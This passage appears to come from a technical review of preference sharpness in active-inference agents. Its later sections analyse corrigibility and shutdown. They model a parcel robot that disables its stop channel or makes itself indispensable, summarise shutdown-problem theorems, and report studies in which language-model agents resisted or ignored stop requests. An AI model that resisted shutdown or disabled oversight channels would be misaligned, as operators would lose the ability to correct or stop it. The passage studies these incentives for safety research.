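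Schwartenbeck and colleagues also compared their model with an experiment on monkeys, which preferred a gamble that revealed its outcome early. The early signal could not change the outcome, but the monkeys' preference for it grew with the amount of water at stake. Adjusting β can't reproduce this pattern in the model. When two gambles offer the same amount of water, their expected log preferences are equal at every β, so only the information distinguishes them, and its value is constant. The model matched the monkeys when its expected γ rose from 0.5 to 2 as the stakes rose, which quadruples the log-odds of choosing the informative gamble. Schwartenbeck and colleagues chose this range, so the result shows that the model can accommodate the data, not that it predicted them.

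### Sharper senses or stronger preferences

An agent with an urgent need can respond either by getting better information about the need or by wanting relief more. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) compared these responses in a simulated forager. "Interoceptive" refers to signals from inside the body.

The forager lives on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile, and dies if its food, water or oxygen runs out. Its food and water levels each drop by one per step. Drinking raises its water level by a third of the range but puts the forager under water, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step. On land, it regains one level per step. The forager plans three steps ahead. It knows the map and how its body changes, but has to learn how its bodily signals relate to its actual needs.

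In the baseline, each signal has a 65% chance of showing the right level. The first intervention raises this to 90% for the need the agent believes is most urgent and lowers it to 52.5% for the other two, so the total stays the same. The second intervention changes C. The log preference for water rises with estimated thirst and that for food with estimated hunger, both between 5 and 15. An empty tile normally has a log preference of −1, but if a need becomes critical, every tile that doesn't relieve it gets −500.

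Grimbly and colleagues ran each version on eleven layouts with eight random seeds per layout. An episode lasted up to 120 steps.

| Version | Share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 |
| Stronger preferences | 0.67 |
| Sharper senses | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Sharper senses produced a statistically clear improvement. It is unclear whether stronger preferences alone helped, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.27. The comparison was also uneven. The agent could direct its senses to any of the three needs, but no tile supplies oxygen, so stronger preferences could not make a useful tile more attractive when oxygen ran low.

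The benefit of sharper senses may not depend on better signals. In a variant run on six of the layouts, the real signals stayed at their baseline accuracy and only the agent's assumptions about their reliability changed, yet survival still rose by 0.33. The gain apparently came from how the agent weighed its signals when it estimated its needs and planned.

Strengthening the agent's preferences kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit, by an average of 5% of that need's range. Sharpening its senses made the agent more certain of its needs but hardly changed this margin.

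In a separate and longer set of runs, stronger preferences also reduced the share of possible need levels the agent visited by 7 to 12 percentage points relative to the baseline (95% interval). The accuracy of the agent's learned model fell by 2 to 4 points when averaged over all levels, but rose slightly on the levels it visited. Sharper senses caused no comparable fall in accuracy.

The forager's learning rule does not include C. C affects learning only through the agent's actions, which determine what it observes. For the same reason, the shaped agents on the nine-tile grid knew one route well and the rest of the grid poorly. The agents with weak preferences in the study by Neacsu and colleagues are the opposite case. All three experiments used small artificial tasks, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably operates in larger ones. An agent with strong preferences will tend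 to know least about the situations its preferences keep it away from.

The survival results were harder to generalise. On the original eleven layouts, stronger preferences alone raised survival by 0.36 on the five where the baseline did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. A plausible explanation is that stronger preferences made the agent commit too heavily to one need, which helps an agent that is already failing and harms one that is coping. Grimbly and colleagues noticed this difference between layouts only after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 new layouts with the analysis fixed in advance. In the new test, they averaged the effect of stronger preferences over agents with and without sharper senses.

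The pattern did not reappear. Stronger preferences changed survival by −0.008 on the 24 hardest layouts, 0.059 on the middle 24 and 0.190 on the easiest 24, an average of 0.08 over all 72. The ranking by difficulty was coarse because the baseline agent survived equally long, about ten steps out of 120, on 51 of the layouts. Sharper senses also raised survival, and combining them with stronger preferences raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

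An explanation based on eleven layouts therefore failed on new layouts of the same grid, even though the needs and planner were the same. The small advantage of soft over hard goals in the experiment by Torresan and colleagues comes from one layout, with one starting point and one goal.

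## Preferences learned from experience or set by a higher level

In the examples so far, the designer set C. Even the forager's preference for water, which grew with its thirst, followed a formula that Grimbly and colleagues wrote in advance. An agent can also learn C from its own observations or from demonstrations, or a higher level of the same system can set it. The agent's goals can then change after the designer has finished, so an operator needs to know how fast C changes as well as how sharp it is.

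### Counting outcomes

Agents usually learn C by counting, as they do with A and habits. The agent keeps one count per outcome, and these counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible versions of C. In the simplest scheme, the preference for an outcome is its share of the total count. Each time the agent observes an outcome, it adds one to that outcome's count, so C becomes concentrated on the outcomes the agent observes often.

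Suppose the maze agent starts with its usual preferences of 0.67 for a reward, 0.24 for no reward and 0.09 for a loss. The designer can enter these as counts of 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9, which add up to 10, or as counts a hundred times larger. The agent's first choice is the same either way. Then someone closes both arms for repairs, and the agent observes "no reward" 20 times in a row. The table also shows how raising β from 1 to 4 sharpens the preferences.

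| Starting C (reward, no reward, loss) | Total starting count | C after the 20 observations | Observations until "no reward" overtakes "reward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 10 | 0.22, 0.75, 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1,000 | 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 | 421 |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 10 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 1,000 | 0.96, 0.04, 0.0003 | 964 |

When the arms reopen, both agents with low counts prefer to go without the reward, even if they know where it is. Reversing the preference takes N × (C₁ − C₂) observations, where N is the total starting count and C₁ and C₂ are the starting preferences for the two outcomes. Because C₁ − C₂ is never more than 1, about N observations are enough to reverse the preference, however sharp C is. Sharpening C roughly doubled the time to reversal here, while multiplying the counts by 100 made it about 100 times longer.

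Sharp preferences against rare outcomes are more fragile still. The parcel robot gave damage to a person a probability of 10^−12, a penalty of 27.6 nats, and gave an undelivered parcel a probability of 0.1. If its counts total 10, a single accident gives damage one count out of 11. The penalty drops to 2.4 nats, and the robot treats an injured person as no worse than an undelivered parcel. If the counts total 1,000, one accident still cuts the penalty to 6.9 nats. Under this rule, every accident makes the robot less averse to the next one, so a designer would have to exclude such outcomes from preference learning.

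### Feedback from the agent's own choices

In the closed maze, the agent could not influence what it observed. Normally its preferences guide its actions, which determine its observations, which change its preferences.

Suppose the agent can bring about any of three outcomes with certainty and has nothing to learn from them. The G of each option is then −ln C, and with a flat habit prior the agent chooses an outcome with probability proportional to C^γ. At γ = 1 this is the Pólya urn from the discussion of habits, with outcomes in place of policies. On average, C drifts neither up nor down, but it can drift in any single run, and the starting counts determine how far it tends to move. If the preference for an outcome starts at 0.67, its long-run value has a standard deviation of 0.14 when the starting counts total 10, and 0.015 when they total 1,000.

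Policy precision, γ, helps determine which goals the agent has at the end of this process. If γ is above 1, outcomes with high counts gain more than their share, and eventually the agent brings about the same outcome every time. If γ is below 1, the three shares eventually even out, whatever the designer preferred at the start.

### Agents that learned to seek holes

Sajid and colleagues let agents learn their preferences in a three-by-three version of FrozenLake, a test environment in which a player crosses ice to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. Every outcome started with a count of one, so the agents had no initial preference between the Frisbee and the hole.

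The designer had given all the agents the same specification, but some came across the hole first. An agent can't leave the hole once it has fallen in, so these agents kept observing the same outcome, added to the count for that outcome, and went back to the hole in later episodes. Others happened to reach the Frisbee and learned to seek it in the same way.

In another set of ten runs, the agents also learned the likelihood A. Every tile was attractive at first, because visiting it gave information about both the lake and the agent's own preferences. After five trials, the agent went straight to the hole. By then it was fairly certain of its preferences, although the evidence for them came from its own visits. The agents kept separate preference counts for each time step, so in effect they did their own goal shaping, learning to prefer safe ice for the first three steps and their usual end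 point after that.

Sajid and colleagues count a hole-seeking agent as a success, because active inference only requires it to maintain a consistent pattern of behaviour. They acknowledge that such preferences are undesirable if the designer has a particular goal in mind. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, an active-inference agent would pursue its preferences in any environment, so one that has learned to prefer holes would also seek them on other lakes.

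An agent can adapt to a changing world with fixed preferences. Sajid and colleagues also tested an agent with fixed log preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, and swapped the two locations five times in 500 episodes. The agent failed once after each swap and then recovered, averaging 98.9 points out of 100. Its model already contained both layouts, so it only had to infer which one applied. This gave it an advantage over the reinforcement-learning programs in the comparison, which had to relearn the location.

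### Stable and volatile worlds

When agents learn their preferences, the environment strongly affects how sharp C becomes. In *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, Sajid, Tigas and Friston tested preference-learning agents in a modified FrozenLake that gave no external reward. The agents' model of the lake was fixed, so only their preferences could change. They developed confident preferences and acted on them when the lake was static, but remained uncertain about their preferences and kept exploring when it was volatile. An earlier test of the same approach, which also used three-dimensional mini-worlds, had the same result.

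The counting rule explains the difference. An agent that keeps returning to one outcome in a static world concentrates its counts there, while in a volatile world the same actions lead to different outcomes and the counts spread out. An operator who knows an agent's starting preferences therefore can't predict whether it will become rigid or drift without also knowing how stable its surroundings will be.

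A flat C is harder to change when the agent has seen every outcome many times than when it has seen little. Starting from one count for each of three outcomes, five observations of the same outcome raise its preference to 0.75. If the agent instead first makes 102 observations in a volatile world that produces all three equally often, C is still flat, but each outcome has 35 counts, and it then takes 175 observations of the same outcome to reach 0.75. Gradually discounting old counts would keep the agent flexible, but it would also erase the designer's starting counts.

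The agent can also select which experiences change C. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2022) developed Nore, a method that uses attention and gating mechanisms to select the memories that update the agent's preferences. They compared it with Pepper, an earlier method that strengthens preferences by association, and reported that Nore gives agents preferences that favour exploration. Such preferences are useful for an agent that has to keep learning, but the memory filter gives operators another component to check, because it affects which preferences the agent learns.

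### Learning from experts

An agent that learns C from someone else's behaviour avoids the loop in which its own accidental outcomes become its goals. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert to predict the expert's next observation from the current one. The agent uses this prediction as its preference prior, so outcomes the expert would probably reach have a high log preference.

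C now depends on where the agent is, which matters in tasks such as MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill but can do so only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. C is often a bell curve centred on the goal at every step, which penalises the car for backing away. From the same position, the expert's next observation is further from the goal, so the learned C favours backing away. The demonstrations supply the kind of path that Torresan and colleagues had to specify by hand.

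Shin and colleagues chose actions with a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained to maximise −G, and averaged 50 runs per setting. On MountainCar, agents with the hand-set bell curve learned little, while those with learned preferences solved the task. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents with the hand-set preference also succeeded but learned more slowly. The learned-preference method did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way to infer rewards from behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as the learned-preference method on MountainCar and better on CartPole.

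Removing the information term, which drives curiosity, made no significant difference overall. On CartPole, removing it sped up early learning, apparently because the term was unstable while the agent's model was still poor. Shin and colleagues note that they tested only simple environments and that learning was unstable.

The experts were trained programs from a public collection, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes and disagree. If C is learned from people, their disagreement would set the preference precision. If experts in a given position reach one outcome 95% of the time and another 5%, the log preferences for the two outcomes differ by 2.9 nats. If they split 60 to 40, the difference is 0.4 nats. A soft C could therefore mean that the choice doesn't matter, or that it matters a lot and the experts disagree about it.

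Demonstrations are also a poor source of preferences about disasters, because competent experts rarely have disasters. Suppose an agent learned its preferences by counting outcomes, starting with a count of one for a disaster. After 5,000 safe examples, the penalty for the disaster would be about 8.5 nats. The agent would need about a trillion safe examples to reach the parcel robot's 27.6 nats. Someone therefore has to specify the severity of rare outcomes separately.

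An agent that inferred the expert's whole world model, as Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose, could understand why the expert avoids an outcome. It wouldn't need to estimate how bad the outcome is from how rarely it occurs, but it would have to infer much more from the same behaviour. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), finding and calibrating people's preferences will need significant research, because these preferences are harder to define than the conditions an organism needs to survive.

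### Goals passed down a hierarchy

A hierarchical agent has two or more levels, each with its own model. The upper level plans in large steps, such as going to another room, and the lower level in small ones, such as turning left. When the upper level chooses an action, it gives the lower level a new C.

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) presents a two-level navigation model in which the upper level sets the lower level's goal. If the upper level chooses "move to B", a mapping called the grounding likelihood converts B into a particular state on the lower level's map, and that state becomes the goal. The model contains several such mappings, so one abstract plan can apply to different layouts. But if the agent uses the wrong mapping, it can end up in the wrong place even when the upper level has chosen the right goal.

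The levels themselves can be learned. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) builds abstract states from the states the agent expects to visit after each starting state, and uses lower-level planning to learn abstract actions. This makes planning more efficient, but an operator who wants to set an upper-level goal must first find out what each learned state and action corresponds to.

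An upper level can send the strength of a goal separately from its content. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, propose that the brain does this with two interacting hierarchies, a control hierarchy that passes goals down and a motivational hierarchy that influences their precision according to context. In a parcel robot, one part of the system might send "room A" while another sets the precision β to 10 for medicine and 2 for a brochure. Either part could then fail independently, so the robot might persistently pursue the wrong room or pursue the right one too weakly to get there.

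### Orders, errors and discretion

Suppose a dispatcher program orders the robot to deliver to one of two rooms. It gives the ordered room a score of 1 and the other 0, with sharpness β. A wrong order always names a room with a "closed" sign, and the robot's own preference against delivering there has a strength of 3 nats. When the order is right, both rooms are open and the robot has no preference of its own. With γ = 1 and no habits, the log-odds of obeying are β for a right order and β − 3 for a wrong one.

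| β | Chance of obeying a right order | Chance of obeying a wrong order | Correct deliveries if 10% of orders are wrong | Correct deliveries if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 75% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 87% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 91% | 82% |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.999 | 90% | 70% |

At β = 10 the robot follows almost all of the dispatcher's orders, including the wrong ones. With a softer C, it refuses some wrong orders but also some right ones. If the dispatcher is right nine times in ten, the best entry in the table beats near-total obedience by only one percentage point. The case for discretion is much stronger when three orders in ten are wrong.

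Most disobedience to right orders comes from randomness, which a higher γ removes. At β = 2 and γ = 10, the robot obeys almost every right order and almost no wrong ones. This works because the signs in the example are always accurate. If someone forgot to turn the sign round at an open office, the same robot would almost always refuse to deliver there, even if the dispatcher knew it was open.

Soft orders also become less reliable as they pass through more levels. At β = 3 and γ = 1, a correct order passing through three levels reaches the end intact only 86% of the time, even though each level follows it with probability 0.95.

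An upper level can also pass its uncertainty to a lower level through the lower level's preferences, C. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) describes an arm with two agents. The upper agent estimates the probability that each object is a target, and these probabilities directly weight the lower agent's preferences for covering the objects. The upper agent never reduces its estimate to a single set of targets. The lower agent then samples many sequences of motor torques, predicts their results and picks one.

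For example, suppose the upper agent gives a cup a probability of 0.55 and a bowl 0.45. A movement that fully covers the cup and misses the bowl scores 0.55, while one that covers 60% of each scores 0.60, so the arm chooses the movement that covers both. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 0.90 and 0.60, and the arm goes for the cup. An upper agent that passed down only the most probable target would send the arm to the cup in both cases. In the published system, the lower agent also shares its unweighted predictions for each object, which the upper agent uses to choose a query. The lower agent plans the movement after the feedback arrives, so a soft C can be temporary, lasting only until the query is answered.

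Goals also have to be translated between timescales. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* gives the example of an agent that instructs a user. An action may benefit the user only after many episodes, but the agent needs preferences that guide its behaviour within a single episode. These short-term preferences stand in for the real aim, and the sharper they are, the more an error in the translation matters.

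The levels may also learn at different speeds. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, one participant objects that active inference usually encodes preferences as priors that never update. Another replies that in a deep hierarchy only the deepest priors, such as those about body temperature, need to be fixed, and that predictions at the other levels all act as preferences to some extent, more so the slower the level updates. On this view, the upper levels should have high starting counts. A lower level that receives a new C with every order has little time to drift. But if the dispatcher's own preferences drift, a sharp C will carry the change to every robot it directs.

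## How preference sharpness affects response to an operator

The dispatcher controlled its robot by setting the robot's preference prior, C. An operator can also leave C unchanged and correct the agent by giving it an order it prefers to obey or information it uses. Sharpness affects each of these three methods differently.

### Rewriting the preferences

Rewriting C changes the agent's preferences at any β. If an operator cuts the score of a delivery from 1 to 0, the robot stops preferring deliveries at its next decision, whether β was 1 or 1,000, although it keeps its habits. If the agent learns C by counting, the operator also has to replace the old counts.

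The agent has a reason to resist having its preferences rewritten only if it foresees the change, and the usual schemes don't let it do so. The standard and sophisticated planners both score the future with the agent's present preferences (C), so neither represents a future in which the agent has different goals. This is convenient for operators, but it would probably not hold for an agent that predicted its own behaviour.

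Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent treats its goal as settled and thinks an override could never correct a mistake, the possibility of an override lowers its expected success at almost any goal. Even a goal of human welfare, which rules out harming people in general, doesn't rule out managing the few who hold the override. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. The incentive reverses if the agent expects overrides to correct its errors.

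### An order the agent prefers to obey

Suppose an operator tells the parcel robot to stop halfway through a delivery. Stopping reduces R by 1 unit, but C also includes a separate preference for obeying stop orders, fixed at 3 nats. With a flat habit prior, equal information and γ = 1, the log-odds of obeying are 3 − β. A designer could instead score obedience in units of R, so that β multiplies both preferences.

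| β | Obeying worth 3 nats | Obeying worth 3 units of R | Obeying worth 0.5 units of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | above 0.9999 | 0.007 |

When β multiplies both the delivery preference and the preference for obeying, raising β makes the robot act on the stronger one more reliably. It doesn't change their ratio, which determines whether the robot obeys. If the preference for obeying is instead fixed at 3 nats, raising β strengthens only the delivery preference and so changes the ratio. A designer who sharpens the delivery goal to make the robot more dependable can therefore make it stop obeying the operator.

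The 0.88 at β = 1 also slightly overstates how well the robot responds to orders, because at that setting it stops 27% of the time without one.

A habit can supply the same 3 nats if E makes obeying about 20 times as probable as carrying on. The two versions behave identically at γ = 1 but differently at other values, because γ multiplies preferences but not habit. At β = 1 and γ = 4, the robot that prefers to obey does so more than 99.9% of the time, while the robot that obeys from habit does so 27% of the time.

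The ratio also depends on the job. If obeying is worth 3 units of R, it outweighs a job worth 1 but not a job worth 4. At β = 10, the robot would almost always stop during the first job and almost never during the second, so an operator who had tested it only on low-value jobs would have seen it obey almost every time.

C also has to specify whose orders count. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested this with agents built on seven language models. They inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of programming and computer work and gave the agents a tool for checking the sender's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the agents failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three settings, with a high of 11.7% for one model in one setting. In the sessions taken from real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine,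 and some agents explained that the task came first.

In a separate test without the signature tool, Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request in files that the agents read as part of the task. The correct response was to ignore it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model with the 11.7% failure rate, never stopped. Language models have no separate C or β, so these figures don't test the formula. But the parcel robot would have the same problem, since a strong preference for obeying anything that looks like a stop order would make it obey forged ones too.

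### An order that carries information

An agent with no preference for obeying may still stop if the order changes its beliefs. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) builds on this idea with an agent that has a reason to let a person switch it off because it knows its estimate of what is valuable may be wrong.

Suppose 2% of the robot's routes are dangerous. A completed delivery scores 1, stopping scores 0 and an accident scores −9. Carrying on along a dangerous route always causes an accident. Before any order, carrying on has an expected R of 0.8. A careful operator sends a stop order on 90% of dangerous routes and 5% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the order raises the probability of danger from 2% to 27%, and the expected R of carrying on falls to −1.69. A careless operator also stops the robot on 90% of dangerous routes, but on 30% of safe ones. An order from this operator raises the probability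 of danger only to 6%, so carrying on still has an expected R of 0.42.

| β | Chance of stopping, careful operator | Chance of stopping, careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.01 |

Sharp preferences make the robot more responsive to the careful operator and less responsive to the careless one. This effect depends on the operator's reliability according to the robot's model, which may be wrong. A robot that was certain its route was safe would ignore both operators, because no evidence could raise its estimate of the danger above zero.

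The closest experiments with people concern this kind of firmness in belief. The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a simulation by Ohata and Tani in which a robot and a human imitated each other's movements. When their movements differed, the robot usually switched to the human's. It tended to keep its own when the complexity term, which penalises beliefs for departing from the prior, had more weight in the model.

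Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, tried something similar on a physical humanoid robot while one of them guided its arms by hand. The robot lowered the weight on its learned movements when it had fit the recent motion poorly, and raised it when the fit improved. Lower weights coincided with better predictions and less conflict between the robot's motors and the operator's hands.

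In both studies, the weight is part of variational free energy, F, and controls how far the robot's beliefs can move from what it has learned. Because the weight is not β, the results show that a robot can become more yielding without any change in how sharply it prefers its goals, but they don't show what changing β would do.

### An order the agent can foresee

So far the order has already arrived. An agent that plans ahead can also act on the chance that one will come.

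Suppose a stop order has a probability of 0.3, and the robot can disable the channel that carries it, which reduces R by 0.2. The robot's C makes it obey every order it receives, but gives obeying an order no more value than never receiving one. A completed delivery is worth 1 and a stopped one 0. Leaving the channel open is then worth 0.7, and disabling it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At γ = 1, the robot disables the channel with probability 0.52 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 10 and 0.99 at β = 50.

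This robot would pass any obedience test in which it received an order. It prefers obeying an order to disobeying it, but that preference does not apply if it disables the channel, because it then receives no order.

An agent can also avoid an order in less visible ways. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes obeying a shutdown instruction from influencing whether a person gives it, and observes that an obedient agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the robot could become the only one that knows the delivery routes, at a loss of 0.05 in value, and this cut the chance of an order to 0.1. That option would be worth 0.85. The robot would prefer it to disabling the channel, and the operator would have no broken channel to repair.

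These values assume a planner that branches on future observations, so the robot predicts that it will obey an order to stop. The standard planner compares fixed action sequences, so it can't represent "stop if ordered". If carrying on against an order scores −2, its best sequence with the channel open is to keep working whatever happens, which is worth only 0.1. At β = 10, the standard planner disables the channel more than 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the branching planner. The standard planner underestimates the value of leaving the channel open because it doesn't predict that it will obey.

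The values also leave out information gain. If the robot is curious about whether the order will come, leaving the channel open adds an expected information gain of 0.611 nats, the entropy of a 30% chance. The robot then disables the channel 37% of the time at β = 1, and the two options have equal value at β = 6.1. At β = 50 curiosity hardly matters, and the robot still disables the channel 99% of the time. Soft preferences do protect the channel here, but the protection would disappear if the robot could learn the operator's intentions another way.

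### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about incentives of this kind. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, so it gives up nothing else by interfering. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause one. The central condition, Better Chances, is that an agent that prefers one outcome to another also prefers a higher probability of the preferred outcome. Another is that the agent is indifferent to the act of interfering itself.

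If the robot can also provoke a certain order, at a penalty of 0.2, it shows both kinds of interference when its designer varies the score for being told to stop and then stopping.

| Score for stopping when ordered | Leave the channel open | Disable it | Provoke an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

The robot leaves the channel alone when this score is between about 0.33 and 1.29, and a higher β makes it do so more reliably. This range exists only because interfering carries a penalty. Without a penalty, as in the theorem, the robot would have a reason to interfere at every score except exactly 1, where being stopped is as good as finishing.

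Thornley's second theorem suggests that such exact ties are rare in useful agents. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, between two runs of the same length, prefers the one that yields more facts. If a short run and a long run can each yield from 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 possible pairs of outcomes. If the agent's preferences are complete (it can compare any two prospects) and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. An active-inference agent meets both requirements, because G assigns every policy a number.

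The third theorem concerns patience, meaning a willingness to accept less now for more later. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. In active inference, patience depends largely on the planning horizon. If the robot expects ten further deliveries, and a stop order with a probability of 0.3 would end them all, it will give up as much as 3 units of R to disable the channel. With only one further delivery, it will give up at most 0.3. β doesn't appear in this calculation, because it multiplies present and future R alike. A shorter horizon would make the robot less willing to give up R to disable the channel, but also less useful, which is the trade-off that worries Thornley.

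Two of Thornley's assumptions fit sharp preferences better than soft ones. The first is that an agent never takes an action it disprefers. A robot that samples its actions at β = 1 and γ = 1 leaves the channel open nearly half the time, whereas one that always takes the most probable action would disable it every time, at any β above zero, if its options were equally informative. The second is Better Chances, which an agent that values information can violate. At β = 1, if interference carried no penalty, a robot that prefers unpredictable outcomes would most prefer a 73% chance of finishing. It would still be unsafe near a stop button, because if operators normally stopped it 1% of the time, it would prefer to raise that to 27%.

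One remedy is to make the agent averse to interfering, but Thornley doubts that training can make this aversion both general and strong enough. There are many ways to interfere, and nobody can yet measure the strength of a trained aversion. A designer who writes C by hand can see how strong the aversion is. A fixed penalty of 3 nats for disabling the channel lowers the chance of disabling it to 0.05 at β = 1, but only to 0.88 at β = 50. Generality remains a problem because the penalty applies only to actions that the robot's model classifies as interference.

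### Whether resistance leads to catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions how far this supports arguments that AI threatens human existence. Those arguments hold only if agents whose actions were leading to catastrophe would continue after being asked to stop.

Thorstad's main objection to using the first theorem is that the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. A request also gives an agent information. If the agent takes a person's intervention as a sign of danger, it may come to prefer shutdown, and if it cares about human wishes, it won't be indifferent to defying them. Supporters of the catastrophe argument would have to show that agents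 will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

These points apply to an order that has arrived, but they don't fully address an order the agent foresees. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests. The parcel robot obeys every request it receives but still prefers to cut the channel before one arrives.

The idea of a request as evidence extends to that case. Suppose, as before, that 2% of routes are dangerous, and that disabling the channel carries no penalty. With the careful operator, leaving the channel open and obeying every order is worth 0.913, because the orders prevent most accidents, while disabling it is worth 0.8. At β = 50, the robot therefore keeps the channel open 99.6% of the time. With the careless operator, an open channel is worth only 0.668, so the robot disables it. Thorstad is therefore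 right that resistance doesn't follow from having a goal, but this is reassuring only if the agent models its operators as useful critics.

Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen language models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving mathematics problems. When explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, two of them resisted in 2% of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. None of the tasks involved serious harm. The later figures from Biyani and colleagues are also consistent with resistance being usually uncommon but dependent on the model and the situation. But Biyani and colleagues told their agents how to stop, so unclear instructions can't explain all of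 the resistance.

Some proposed designs remove the incentive by making agents neutral about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes the agents perform worse.

### Why flat preferences don't produce obedience

Sharp task preferences can outweigh an order, and softening them makes an agent more obedient if its preference for obeying stays in place. With β = 0 for deliveries and a fixed preference of 3 nats for obeying, the robot stops 95% of the time when told to. However, its preference for obeying is still fairly sharp, and without an order it has no reason to deliver anything.

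If C is completely flat, the robot has no reason to follow or resist an order to stop. When its options offer equal information, it chooses among them at random. It therefore stops half the time if there is one way to stop and one way to carry on, and one time in five if there are four ways to carry on. These rates would be the same without the order, and raising γ does not change them.

In practice, a robot that carries on usually gains more information than one that stands still, so at a high γ curiosity alone would keep it going, as it kept the robot with flat preferences inspecting rooms. The operator would find it just as hard to stop as a robot defending a goal.

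Flat preferences also prevent the operator from correcting the robot by giving it information. Learning that a route is dangerous can't change the robot's choice if an accident is as acceptable to it as a delivery. Of the three corrections, only rewriting C still works, because it gives the robot preferences.

### Empowerment and the claim about internal control

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, argue that rewriting or shaping preferences becomes more important as agents become more capable. They measure capability by empowerment, the most information that an agent's action can carry about its next observation under any way of choosing actions. When each action always leads to the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

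The example is a variant of the earlier T-maze, with cheese as the reward and a shock as the loss. The agent has three actions, left, right and cue, and plans one step ahead. At the start, left and right both lead to cheese or a shock at even odds, so they count as one action and empowerment is 1 bit. Each arm is a trap where every later action gives the same observation, so empowerment there is 0. After the agent reads the cue, all three actions have different, known results, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

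Wilson and colleagues conclude from these values that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints. Agents with intermediate empowerment respond to direct external controls and to preference shaping, and those with the highest empowerment need controls that work through their own model, such as social norms or changes to their preferences.

The maze doesn't test this claim, because it contains no operator. Nobody gives the agent an order, blocks its way or edits its C, so there is no response to compare across the three values. The values also describe positions in the maze more than kinds of agent. One agent can go from 1 bit to 1.58 by reading the cue and then to 0 by collecting the cheese, but the right way to govern it probably doesn't change with each move.

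This version of empowerment also can't show what sharpness does, because its calculation doesn't include C. Wilson and colleagues also describe an "actual" empowerment that takes preferences into account. They give it as 0 for an agent that loves cheese, because that agent always makes the same choice. Actual empowerment can be estimated as the information carried by the actions the agent takes. After the cue, with scores of 1 for cheese, 0 for the cue and −1 for a shock, the estimate is 1.58 bits at β = 0, 1.20 at β = 1 and 0.13 at β = 4. Sharper preferences lower the estimate without reducing the agent's abilities.

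For an operator, the more relevant quantity is how much their signals influence the agent. *AvE* (2020), which uses empowerment to train assistants, mentions one such measure, human-to-agent empowerment. For the robot that gets either a stop order or no order, we can take this to be the most information the operator's signal can carry about whether the robot stops. If obeying is worth a fixed 3 nats, the operator's influence is 0.30 bits at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 3 and 0.0004 at β = 10. It peaks at β = 1.5, because a robot with softer preferences often stops without being told to, and one with sharper preferences often ignores the order. If obeying is instead worth 3 units of R, influence rises with β, from 0.30 bits at β = 1 to 0.85 at β = 3 and almost the full 1 bit at β = 10.

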